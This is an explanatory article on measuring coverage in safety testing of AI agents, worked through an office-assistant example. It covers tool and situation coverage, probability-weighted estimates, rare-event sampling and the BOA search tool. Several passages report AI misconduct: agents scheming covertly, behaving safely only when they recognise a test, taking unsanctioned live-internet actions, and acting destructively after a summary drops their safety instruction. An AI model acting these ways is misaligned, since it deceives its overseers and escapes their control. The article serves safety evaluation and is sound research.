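| Criterion | Separates A from B? | Separates C from D? |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool once | no | no |
| Each tool with each class of argument | yes | no |
| Sequences of tool names | no | no |
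| Sequences of names and arguments | yes | no |
| Graph of permissions | no | no |

The permission graph does no better here than plain tool coverage. The office assistant is a single agent with five allowed tools, so its graph has six requirements and no restrictions. The assistant may use `send_mail`, but the confidentiality rule limits what it may send to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which developers have to define permissions, including the visible tools, call arguments, the data a tool returns and the authority one agent passes to another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's graph records which tools each agent may use and which agents it may hand over to, but not permissions for arguments or data.

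No criterion in the table separates C from D, because only the result of `ask_user` differs. Testers could treat "yes" and "no" as separate items, but a suite might then cover "no" in an unrelated task about the canteen menu and never include run D. They need to record the answer together with the email that follows, for example with the four-state monitor from the discussion of paths. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) looks for unsafe patterns of tool calls that existing benchmarks miss, so the choice of what to record also affects such audits.

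### A shell puts everything under one name

Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. With a shell, the office assistant could search, read, copy and delete files, and on most computers send them over the internet, but all of this would count as a single tool. If one test uses the shell to list the files in a folder, the shell counts as covered, and a later command that uploads the whole Finance folder doesn't change the score.

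Coding agents normally rely on very few tools. The test system in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has fifteen tools, but a model typically gets only two, one that runs commands and one that edits files. In one configuration for OpenAI's models, the shell is the only tool, so tool coverage is complete after the first call. Agents with more tools also rely heavily on the shell. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the shell accounted for 50.5 to 87.8 percent of tool calls on the DABStep benchmark and 53.2 to 79.5 percent on Terminal Bench.

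Sequences of tool calls lose information for the same reason. In an experiment with office tasks, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that agents with only a shell made fewer tool calls than agents with only specialised tools, while about the same share of calls succeeded. The shell agents probably made fewer calls because one command can combine operations that would otherwise each need a separate call. For example, an assistant that reads the budget with `read_file` and emails it with `send_mail` leaves a sequence of two calls in the log. With a shell, it can do both in one command, which the log records as a single call.

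Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by not offering a shell. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, rules out a single universal tool in its tool-building instructions and requires at least 15 specialised ones. This makes the log more informative and tool coverage harder to achieve. But a high score in such an environment is weak evidence about an agent that will have a shell when people use it.

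An alternative is to examine the shell commands themselves. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost two million tool calls by coding agents working with real users, sorts shell calls into categories such as file handling and version control. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* counts individual commands and finds that their mix varies considerably between types of task, even where the shell is the dominant tool in all of them.

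Splitting the shell by command gives testers a longer list but doesn't solve the problem. A single command such as `cp` can copy a harmless file or a sensitive one. Others, such as `python`, are as unlimited as the shell itself because they run any program the agent writes, and there are too many possible programs to list.

Testers can instead record what a command does to its environment. Huo and colleagues say that coverage measures for agents should count these side effects, along with patterns of tool use, memory states and delegation. The operating system can log which files a program opens and which computers it contacts, however the agent wrote the command. If someone has marked the confidential files and the external addresses, testers can check whether any run has opened a confidential file and then contacted an external address. They still may not know what the program sent, because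 it could have read many other files before connecting.

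## Situation-type coverage: counting circumstances instead of actions

If the office assistant has a shell, testers can learn little about what it did from a log of its tool calls. They can instead measure situation coverage, which is the share of listed situation types in which they have placed the agent. "Send Dana the draft budget" counts as one situation, with a trusted user, a confidential file and an unclear recipient, whichever tools the assistant uses.

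### Origins in robot testing

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed the criterion for autonomous robots such as delivery vehicles. They worried that a robot can fail in circumstances its software doesn't address. Suppose a vehicle's software treats dry, wet and icy roads differently. Tests in all three conditions could exercise all of that code, yet the vehicle might have no sensible way to drive on snow. Code coverage can't reveal such a missing path fault, and tests based on the requirements will also miss it if no requirement covers snow.

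A second argument is that testers may make the same wrong assumptions as the programmers. Testers who first list types of terrain, weather and road user, and then combine them into tests, are more likely to include a case that the programmers overlooked.

Alexander and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car in a simulated road network. If roads can leave a junction in four directions, there are 15 possible junction shapes. The car may also meet four types of road user, namely cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. Testing each shape and each type at least once means covering 15 + 4 = 19 items. Testing every type at every shape means covering 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. The longer list is more useful, because a car that misjudges how long a lorry takes to turn may be dangerous only at certain junctions. But the danger may also depend on the direction the lorry comes from,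 which the 60 combinations don't specify, so a test suite could cover them all and still miss the problem.

Testers can record which situations a test covers before the run, from the map, or afterwards, from what happened. If the map contains a lorry and a crossroads, the first method may count the combination even if the car never meets the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues consider the second method more powerful, although it is harder to plan for.

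There is little evidence that situation coverage finds more faults than random testing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared the two on a simple simulated vehicle with deliberately inserted faults, and situation coverage performed only very slightly better. Roboticists still use situation coverage. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies it to a drone that flies in a mine, and combines it with a monitor that detects safety violations during each run.

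### A grid for the office assistant

For the office assistant, a tester might choose four factors with three values each:

- **Who asks:** the user, a colleague by email, or a stranger by email
- **Sensitivity of the data:** public (the canteen menu), internal (meeting notes) or confidential (the draft budget)
- **Clarity of the instruction:** it gives an exact address, a name that fits two people, or no recipient
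- **What has failed so far:** nothing, a search, or an attempt to get an answer from the user

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A tester who can't run them all can choose tests so that every pair of values from different factors occurs at least once. Four factors form six pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers six of them, so nine tests could be enough if no pair occurs twice. The table shows such a suite.

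| Test | Who asks | Data | Recipient | Failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | public | exact address | nothing |
| 2 | user | internal | two matches | search |
| 3 | user | confidential | none given | no answer from user |
| 4 | colleague | public | two matches | no answer from user |
| 5 | colleague | internal | none given | nothing |
| 6 | colleague | confidential | exact address | search |
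| 7 | stranger | public | none given | search |
| 8 | stranger | internal | exact address | no answer from user |
| 9 | stranger | confidential | two matches | nothing |

The suite covers all 54 pairs but only 9 of the 81 full combinations, and the task "send Dana the draft budget" is not one of the nine. In that task, the user makes the request, the data is confidential, two people match the name and nothing has failed. Each pair of those values occurs in the table. For example, test 9 combines confidential data with two matching names.

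But in test 9 the request comes from a stranger. A careful assistant would refuse to send the budget, so it would never have to choose between the two Danas. The tester would tick the pair "confidential, two matches" before the run, but would not learn from the run how the assistant handles that pair. The tester would notice this problem if they ticked boxes only after the run.

Covering every group of three values would solve the problem, because at least one test would then combine the user, the budget and the two Danas. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 such groups. A suite of 27 tests can cover all 108.

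### How many factors a failure needs

Testing factors in pairs or small groups makes sense if most failures depend on only a few of them. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to occur together to trigger recorded software failures. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

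The evidence comes from earlier studies and 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. One earlier study covered 15 years of medical device recalls. In 97 percent of the 109 cases with enough information, testing all pairs of settings could have detected the fault, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. Another study examined the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, where one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of documented failures and none needed more than six. Across all the software reviewed, the most complex failures needed four to six conditions.

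Covering every combination of values within small groups of inputs, rather than across all inputs at once, can greatly reduce the number of tests. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10^20 combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues, one tool can cover all pairs with 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests may be enough for all groups of four. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that covering pairs alone is not enough and recommends covering groups of four to six.

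The nine tests fall well short of that advice. The assistant's grid has only four factors, so covering every group of four means running all 81 combinations. The method saves more when there are many factors. Twenty factors with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues' rough estimate is that about 200 tests could cover every group of four.

Of 342 recalls of medical devices, 233 lacked enough information to count the conditions behind the failure, and failures with complicated causes may be harder to document. In a spacecraft's planning software, testing all pairs found more than 80 percent of two classes of bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as most agents do.

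### Does this carry over to language models?

An if-statement usually checks only a few conditions, which may be why so few factors trigger most software failures. A language model's choice can depend on anything in its context, so there is less reason to expect a limit of four or six factors.

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from single prompts. They described harmful requests by eight features, such as the category of harm, the level of politeness and the kinds of spelling errors. A language model turned each combination of features into a prompt, and a second model judged whether the response was unsafe. They then compared several ways of choosing combinations, testing each of six models for two hours.

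Tests chosen to cover groups of four features found about as many unsafe answers as tests chosen at random. An evolutionary search, which mixes the features of prompts that have produced the least safe answers, found failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative on average. The share of its tests that produced an unsafe answer ranged from 27 percent for GPT-5-chat to 80 percent for Mistral 7B.

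But a tester who wants coverage also cares how varied the failures are. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and measured how many clusters each method reached. For four of the six models, random choice and groups of four reached more clusters than the evolutionary search. On DeepSeek-V3, random choice reached 89 percent of the clusters, groups of four reached 88 percent, and the search reached 79 percent. The search repeatedly varies successful attacks, which apparently led it to find more failures but fewer kinds of failure.

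The experiment doesn't refute the rule about small groups, because it didn't measure how many features each failure needed. When unsafe answers are this common, random prompts elicit plenty of them, and systematic combinations can add little. They might help more if failures were rare and depended on unusual combinations. The experiment also didn't involve agents with long trajectories.

Combination testing also assumes that a test with the right combination will always trigger the failure, but an agent may break the rule in only some of its runs. Running each of the nine tests 30 times takes 270 runs, and running all 81 combinations 30 times each takes 2,430.

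### How agent benchmarks divide situations

Designers of safety benchmarks already sort tasks into types, though not all of them sort by circumstance. The table compares three benchmarks from 2026. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second.

| Benchmark | Categories | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 8 sources of risk, 14 ways to fail, 10 kinds of harm | 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe |
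| BeSafe-Bench | 9 risk categories, 4 kinds of environment | 1,312 tasks |
| *LPS-Bench* | 9 risk types, 7 task domains | 570 cases from 65 scenarios |

ATBench's three lists give 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations. Each of its 497 unsafe trajectories has one main label from each list, so the benchmark can cover at most 44 percent of the combinations. It could include every pair of labels with as few as 140 trajectories, though some pairs may make no sense. Only the first list describes what the agent faces. The other two describe what it did wrong and what harm followed. ATBench tests whether judges recognise unsafe trajectories, so covering every label would show that a judge had seen many kinds of failure, not that a particular agent had faced those situations.

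BeSafe-Bench places agents in working environments, such as websites, phones and simulated homes. By design, it excludes malicious users and third parties, so the stranger who emails the office assistant to ask for the budget would fall outside its scope. For web and phone tasks, GPT-5 chose the most relevant risk category for each task and rewrote the task to include it. This keeps the tasks plausible, but the number of tests in each category then depends on GPT-5's choices.

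The types in LPS-Bench are closer to situations. Four of the nine involve ordinary users, including one where the agent fills gaps in an unclear instruction with false assumptions. The other five involve someone who tries to mislead the agent, for example by inventing earlier steps in the conversation. BeSafe-Bench also has nine categories, but a suite that covered all of them could still miss more than half of the types in LPS-Bench.

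The survey of 40 agent safety benchmarks by Li and colleagues shows how such gaps add up. They counted how many benchmarks have each of ten risks as a main focus:

| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
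| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Effects on the wider environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

The total is 49 because some benchmarks have more than one focus. All six privacy benchmarks, for example, test privacy together with another risk. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when a tester rephrases a request, but none focuses on it.

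The survey also records where the pressure to behave unsafely comes from, such as the user, the environment or the agent's own tendencies. Combining this with the type of risk reveals further gaps. The six benchmarks dedicated to memory all rely on pressure from the environment, mostly attacks, and all check for individual unsafe actions. None tests what happens when an agent forgets a safety instruction without being attacked. As with the 19 and 60 boxes in the road network, the surveyed benchmarks cover each category but miss many combinations.

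### Situations nobody listed

The list can contain only situations that somebody thought of, so the denominator is as uncertain as it was for states in an open environment. The survey gives the example of an agent whose context has filled up. The scaffold then typically replaces earlier text with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents went on to take destructive actions, but found no benchmark that tests for this. The office assistant's grid has no factor for a full context either, so a suite could cover all 81 combinations using only short tasks that never fill it.

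The grid also doesn't record whether the assistant can reach the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. To learn how the assistant behaves with such access, a tester would have to add it as a factor.

Even the confidentiality rule isn't fully represented, because no factor covers whether the recipient works for the company. Every email in the suite could go to the company's own finance department. Adding a factor with the values "inside" and "outside" doubles the number of combinations to 162.

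Alexander and colleagues accept that a list will be incomplete and recommend situation coverage only alongside other criteria. They also suggest filling each box several times with different, partly random tests, which may turn up circumstances outside the list. Language models can help vary the tests. For example, SafeAudit, the tool presented in *Who Tests the Testers?*, changes the user's role and business context from one scenario to the next. Even an incomplete list makes it much easier for other people to notice a missing factor than a set of 200 unsorted tasks does.

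### Changing the labels to change the score

The nine tests cover 9 of 81 combinations, or 11 percent. If the tester deletes the factor for earlier failures, 27 combinations remain and the same tests cover 33 percent. If the tester also deletes the factor for instruction clarity, nine combinations remain and coverage rises to 100 percent. Splitting categories lowers coverage. The benchmarks compared in *LPS-Bench* have between 3 and 20 risk categories, so their coverage percentages can't be compared.

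Testers can limit this by publishing the list before they run the tests. They also need a reason for each division. Alexander and colleagues consider a criterion convincing only if there are grounds to assume homogeneity within each type, such as past failures of similar systems or a model of how the system works. Testers can also check this assumption directly. If the assistant always asks for confirmation when a colleague requests the budget by email but not when the colleague requests it by chat, "colleague" should be split into two values.

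Even with a fixed list, people may disagree about which label applies. When reviewers checked all of ATBench's trajectories, they changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 detailed labels, affecting 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. Automatic labelling is much less reliable. GPT-5.4 identified the correct source of risk in 33.6 percent of unsafe trajectories, and a smaller model built for this kind of diagnosis did so in 46.8 percent. A coverage score based on such labels could mark the wrong situations as covered. The problem is smaller if the tester constructs each situation, because the tester knows who sent the request and how sensitive the file is.

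### The order of situations

A long task can pass through several situations, and the grid doesn't record their order. Suppose that in one run, a stranger asks the assistant for the canteen menu, and then the user asks for a summary of the draft budget. In a second run, the requests arrive in the opposite order. Both runs cover the same two situations, but in the second, the assistant already has the budget in its context when it writes to the stranger.

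Counting ordered pairs of situations would distinguish the two runs, but there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible pairs, and each situation added to the sequence multiplies that number by 81. Path coverage has the same exponential growth with sequences of actions.

As with the finer state abstraction, recording whether the assistant has already read something confidential takes less work. It gives 162 combinations and distinguishes the two runs. LPS-Bench instead includes mistakes in the order of subtasks as one of its nine risk types. This guarantees some tests of order but doesn't show which orders remain untested.

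### Situations that look like tests

A tester may also create the right situation and still get misleading results, because the agent may behave differently if it recognises the situation as a test. The survey lists the risk that an agent could act safely during evaluation and pursue other goals afterwards. In effect, this adds a hidden factor to the grid with two values, "looks real" and "looks like a test". If every situation looks like a test, a full score covers only half of the 162 combinations.

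Agents could plausibly recognise most existing benchmarks as tests. By the survey's count, 34 of the 40 run in simplified sandboxes and only one uses live systems. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic environments tend to produce more unsafe behaviour. They cite rates of 50 to 86 percent for a benchmark with real tools in isolated containers, more than twice the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, where a language model invents the tools' responses. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from realism, let alone from agents recognising a test.

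Small changes to the set-up can change how agents behave. In an experiment on scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user would not approve of), which the survey also cites, removing one tool reduced the scheming rate from 59 to 3 percent. More oversight sometimes increased the rate, by up to 25 percent. In a grid without factors for tools and oversight, these runs would have counted as the same situation. Neither result proves that the agents thought they were in a test.

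Testers can measure the effect of clues by running the same situation in two versions. In one, Dana's address might belong to an obviously invented company and the mailbox might contain only three messages. In the other, the address would look ordinary and the mailbox would hold several years of correspondence. If the agent asks for confirmation more often in the first version, its results in that version are too optimistic. If it asks equally often in both, it may still have noticed a clue that they share, such as a tool that responds faster than a real mail server would.

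## Coverage weighted by probability

A grid of situation types gives every combination the same weight, even if the office assistant meets one of them every day and another once in ten years. Path coverage treats sequences of actions in the same way. Testers can instead weight each kind of behaviour by how likely the agent is to show it. The covered probability mass is then

covered mass = sum of p(k) over all kinds k that appeared in testing

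where p(k) is the probability that a run of the agent belongs to kind k. The remainder is the missing mass, the probability that the next run will show a kind that nobody has seen yet.

Weighted coverage can differ greatly from the share of sequences covered. Suppose 20 sequences of tool calls account for 98 percent of the assistant's runs on a ten-step task, and the other 2 percent are scattered over almost ten million other sequences. A test suite that contains only those 20 sequences covers 98 percent of the probability mass but 0.0002 percent of the sequences.

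Testers don't know the probabilities, so they have to estimate the covered probability mass from the runs. The simplest estimates assume that the runs are independent and that the agent, its tasks and its environment stay the same throughout.

### Three calculations

If an outcome has a probability of 1 percent, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is 0.99^n. This drops below 5 percent at n = 299, so testers need 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the outcome at least once. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs.

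The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the violation rate when testers have seen no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent. Testers who see none in 1,000 runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3 percent.

To find out how much of the agent's behaviour the runs have shown, testers can use the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. If they sort 1,000 runs by the sequence of tools, and 40 sequences appeared exactly once, the estimate is

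chance that the next run shows a new sequence ≈ (sequences seen exactly once) / (runs) = 40 / 1,000 = 4 percent

so the runs have covered about 96 percent of the probability mass. To see why this works, imagine moving one of the runs to the end and asking whether it would have shown anything new. It would if no other run had the same sequence, and that is true of exactly 40 of the 1,000 runs.

In the earlier example of path coverage, 90 of the 200 runs followed a path that appeared only once. The estimated path coverage was 31 percent, but the Good-Turing estimate of the covered mass was 1 − 90/200 = 55 percent.

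A Good-Turing estimate from 1,000 runs can be quite inaccurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability 1 − γ, the error after N runs is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, the error bound is about 16 percentage points, so with an estimate of 4 percent, the missing mass is only guaranteed to be below about 20 percent. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 257,000 runs. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

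The estimate also depends on how testers define a kind. The same 1,000 runs might give these results:

| How testers sort the runs | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the assistant used | 2 | 0.2% |
| Sequence of tool names | 40 | 4% |
| Sequence of names and arguments | 900 | 90% |

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in text that language models produce. Sorting the text by wording counts paraphrases as different kinds, which raises the estimated chance of seeing a new kind.

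### Testing as species discovery

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared software testing with a survey of insects in a rain forest. An ecologist catches a sample, identifies the species and estimates how many the sample missed. A tester runs a sample of inputs and does the same for program behaviours. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in the sample contain almost all the available information about the undiscovered species.

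His main example is a week-long test of an image-processing library with AFL, a popular fuzzer. He defined a species as a path through the program together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found no crashes and 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would show a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million, so the estimated covered mass was 99.9993 percent. But AFL had found only an estimated 77.6 percent of the paths it could reach, according to the formula from ecology that AgentAssay also uses. After another 12 hours, the estimated chance of a new path was below one in a million, and the estimated share of paths found had risen to 97.9 percent.

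Because the definition of a species included whether the program crashed, the first crash would always have been a new species, so the chance of a new species was an upper bound on the chance of a crash. Testers of agents can get the same guarantee by including the oracle's verdict in the definition of a kind. If they sort runs only by the sequence of tool names, the guarantee is lost, because the assistant could email the budget to the supplier in a sequence they have already seen 300 times.

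For a violation that the oracle can recognise, clean runs give a tighter limit than Good-Turing does (0.3 percent compared with 4 percent in the examples above). The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for the broader question of how often the agent will do something that nobody has examined yet. That matters when the oracle recognises only the violations that testers anticipated.

The formula gives a probability only if each run belongs to exactly one kind. If testers count pairs of successive tool calls, a single run may show several new pairs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a program's first run covers 23 parts of its code. All 23 have then appeared once, so the formula gives 23 / 1, which can't be a probability.

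Lee and Böhme's method instead counts the runs that contain at least one item seen in no other run. If the assistant's 1,000 runs contain 40 pairs that appeared only once, but all 40 come from the same 10 runs, the estimate falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. In tests on eight programs, the method's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing error.

### When the estimates fail

These estimates can be badly wrong if testers choose new tests based on earlier results. VeriGrey chooses tests this way using new sequences of tool calls, and AFL does so using new paths. In Böhme's experiments, the estimates for AFL still improved with more inputs, but one forecast was much too low. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the library's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent.

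Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts its search. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Agent testers can avoid this problem by using an adaptive search to find violations and a separate set of ordinary random runs to estimate the covered probability mass.

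The estimates also fail if people use the agent differently from the testers. Suppose the assistant breaks the confidentiality rule in 5 percent of tasks that begin with an email from outside the company, and never in other tasks. If one test in 1,000 begins that way, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing no violation in 1,000 runs. They would report a rate of at most 0.3 percent. But if one in ten real tasks begins with an outside email, the true rate is 0.5 percent.

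OpenAI tries to narrow this gap with deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Testers take the beginnings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next response and check the result. The developers can then forecast before release how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur, and later compare the forecast with what users encounter. Agents that use tools are the hardest to test this way, because testers may have to reconstruct files, mailboxes and other outside data as they were at the time of the original conversation.

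Past use may also be a poor guide to future use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting how risks grow as more people use a model, but states only a hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk.

### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully in one greedy run per request, in which the model always picks its most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 1.6 percent in greedy runs and reached 64 percent with repeated sampling.

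Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. Each harmful answer counts with the weight

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

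Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one set of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the model. They tested it only on short text from two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters.

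Importance sampling is harder with long agent runs because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token 1 percent less likely than the original model, the weight of a 1,000-token run is about 23,000. A few runs like this can dominate the estimate.

Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, which needs only the model's responses and a measure of their severity. It estimates a small probability in stages. Suppose severity is the length of a response, and 10 percent of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens. Among those prompts, 10 percent produce more than 4,000, and 10 percent of these produce more than 16,000. The probability of a response over 16,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, although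 no stage had to estimate a probability below 10 percent.

Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study excessively long and repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. They used artificial prompts and warn that the probabilities don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Applying the method to the confidentiality rule would require a scale between "safe" and "leaked", such as how much of the budget an email reveals.

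### BOA: searching above a likelihood floor

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that testers should search through an agent's possible trajectories instead of sampling them. Their tool, BOA, uses the model's next-token probabilities to explore many continuations of the same task.

BOA leaves out trajectories that are too improbable. A fixed cutoff wouldn't work, because a trajectory's probability shrinks exponentially with its length and even the most ordinary long run would fall below it. The likelihood floor therefore depends on the number of tokens n that the model has written:

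floor(n) = ε × L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens across all runs with at least n tokens, with each run weighted by how often it occurs. The tester chooses ε. With ε = 0.01, a trajectory must be at least one hundredth as likely as the average.

Within a turn (one reply by the model), BOA builds a tree of possible continuations. In the experiments, it grew the tree in chunks of four tokens, with up to ten alternatives at each point. To score a branch, it generated five sample continuations of 100 tokens, and a second model judged how safe they were. BOA explores broadly near the start of the reply, then gives priority to branches that look unsafe.

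When a reply contains a valid tool call, BOA runs the call, adds the result to the context and starts a new tree for the next turn. These trees form a larger tree, which BOA explores one level at a time. For example, if the assistant could start by searching for Dana or by reading the budget, each choice leads to its own tree for the second turn.

BOA also prunes the search by abandoning any branch whose total probability falls below the floor. The paper's pseudocode instead compares a chunk's weight with ε alone, without adjusting for length, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

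The result is a safety score:

safety score = (total probability of safe trajectories above the floor) / (total probability of all trajectories above the floor)

Suppose three of the assistant's trajectories are above the floor. It asks the user first with probability 0.60, sends the budget to finance with probability 0.25 and sends it to the supplier with probability 0.05. The safety score is 0.85 / 0.90, or 94 percent.

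The other 10 percent of the probability lies below the floor and doesn't affect the score. That share can be much larger in long runs, because a few very likely trajectories dominate the average L_n. For example, a model might choose at every token between one option with a probability of 80 percent and another with 20 percent. If ε is 0.01, ten-token runs are above the floor when they contain at most four unlikely choices, and these runs carry 97 percent of the probability. For 100-token runs the limit is 15 unlikely choices, but the average run contains 20, so the runs above the floor carry only 13 percent. A perfect safety score would then leave runs that carry 87 percent of the probability unexamined. Testers could show this by reporting the covered probability mass next to the safety score.

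Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The search had 600 seconds per prompt. They compared it with the benchmark's usual method of one greedy run per prompt. They selected the prompts so that, in greedy runs, all four models behaved safely on some, all four behaved unsafely on others, and the results were mixed on the rest. They describe choosing six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would give 48 prompts, not 72.

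On the prompts that were safe for every model in greedy runs, Llama 3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88, so BOA found unsafe behaviour that the greedy runs had missed. On the mixed prompts, the average was 0.55 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all prompts, the two best models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.53 and 0.52. These averages depend partly on which prompts were chosen, so they don't estimate the models' safety on the whole benchmark.

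A single greedy run is also a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues report that, for most models, BOA generated about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. Random runs using the same number of tokens might have revealed many of the same problems, but the experiment didn't include them. The paper also doesn't report the value of ε or the number of prompts on which BOA and the greedy runs disagreed.

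The score in the experiment may not match its definition. The definition weights trajectories by probability, but in the description of the experiment, the score is the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. In the three-trajectory example, that fraction is 2 of 3, or 67 percent, instead of the weighted 94 percent. Because BOA searches for unsafe branches, an unweighted fraction would tend to make an agent look less safe than it is.

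BOA treats the environment's reply to a tool call as fixed. When the assistant calls `ask_user`, for example, the search follows only one answer, although the user might say yes or no. Testers could run the search once for each answer and combine the results, but they would need to estimate how often each answer occurs. BOA also needs the model's token probabilities, which an online service may not provide.

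### Weighting by severity

Even a correct estimate of the covered mass can mislead about safety, because a very rare trajectory may cause most of the harm. The table gives invented figures for the office assistant. Expected damage is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the damage it causes.

| Kind of run | Probability | Damage | Expected damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes no harm | 98.9899% | €0 | €0 |
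| Sends a colleague the same email twice | 1% | €5 | €0.05 |
| Sends the draft budget to the supplier | 1 in 10,000 | €20,000 | €2 |
| Publishes all customer records | 1 in 1,000,000 | €10 million | €10 |

A suite of 1,000 random runs will almost certainly include a duplicate email. It has about a 10 percent chance of including the budget leak and a 0.1 percent chance of including the publication of customer records. If it includes neither, it still covers 99.99 percent of the probability mass.

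Testers can weight the mass by severity instead:

severity-weighted coverage = (expected damage from kinds seen in testing) / (expected damage from all kinds)

The total expected damage is €12.05 per run, and the suite has triggered only the kind that accounts for €0.05 of it, so its severity-weighted coverage is 0.4 percent. If a targeted search then finds a run that publishes the customer records, coverage rises to 83 percent. The assistant is not yet any safer, but its developers now know about the most important problem.

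Testers don't know the probability or the damage of kinds of behaviour they have never seen. They can multiply the missing mass by the worst damage they consider possible, but the result is rarely useful. With a missing mass of 4 percent and a maximum damage of €10 million, unseen behaviour could cost up to €400,000 per run on average.

Evaluators can assess the risk of an outcome better if they have thought of it in advance. For example, if publishing customer records would cost €10 million, the average cost is below €1 per run only if the agent publishes them in fewer than one in 10 million runs. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 million independent runs without a single case.

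## Whether a high coverage score means that little unsafe behaviour was missed

A high coverage score would be reassuring if test suites with high scores had found nearly all the violations. Nobody can check this directly without a list of all the violations. Researchers who study ordinary software avoid this problem by planting faults in a program and counting how many each test suite detects.

### Suites of equal size

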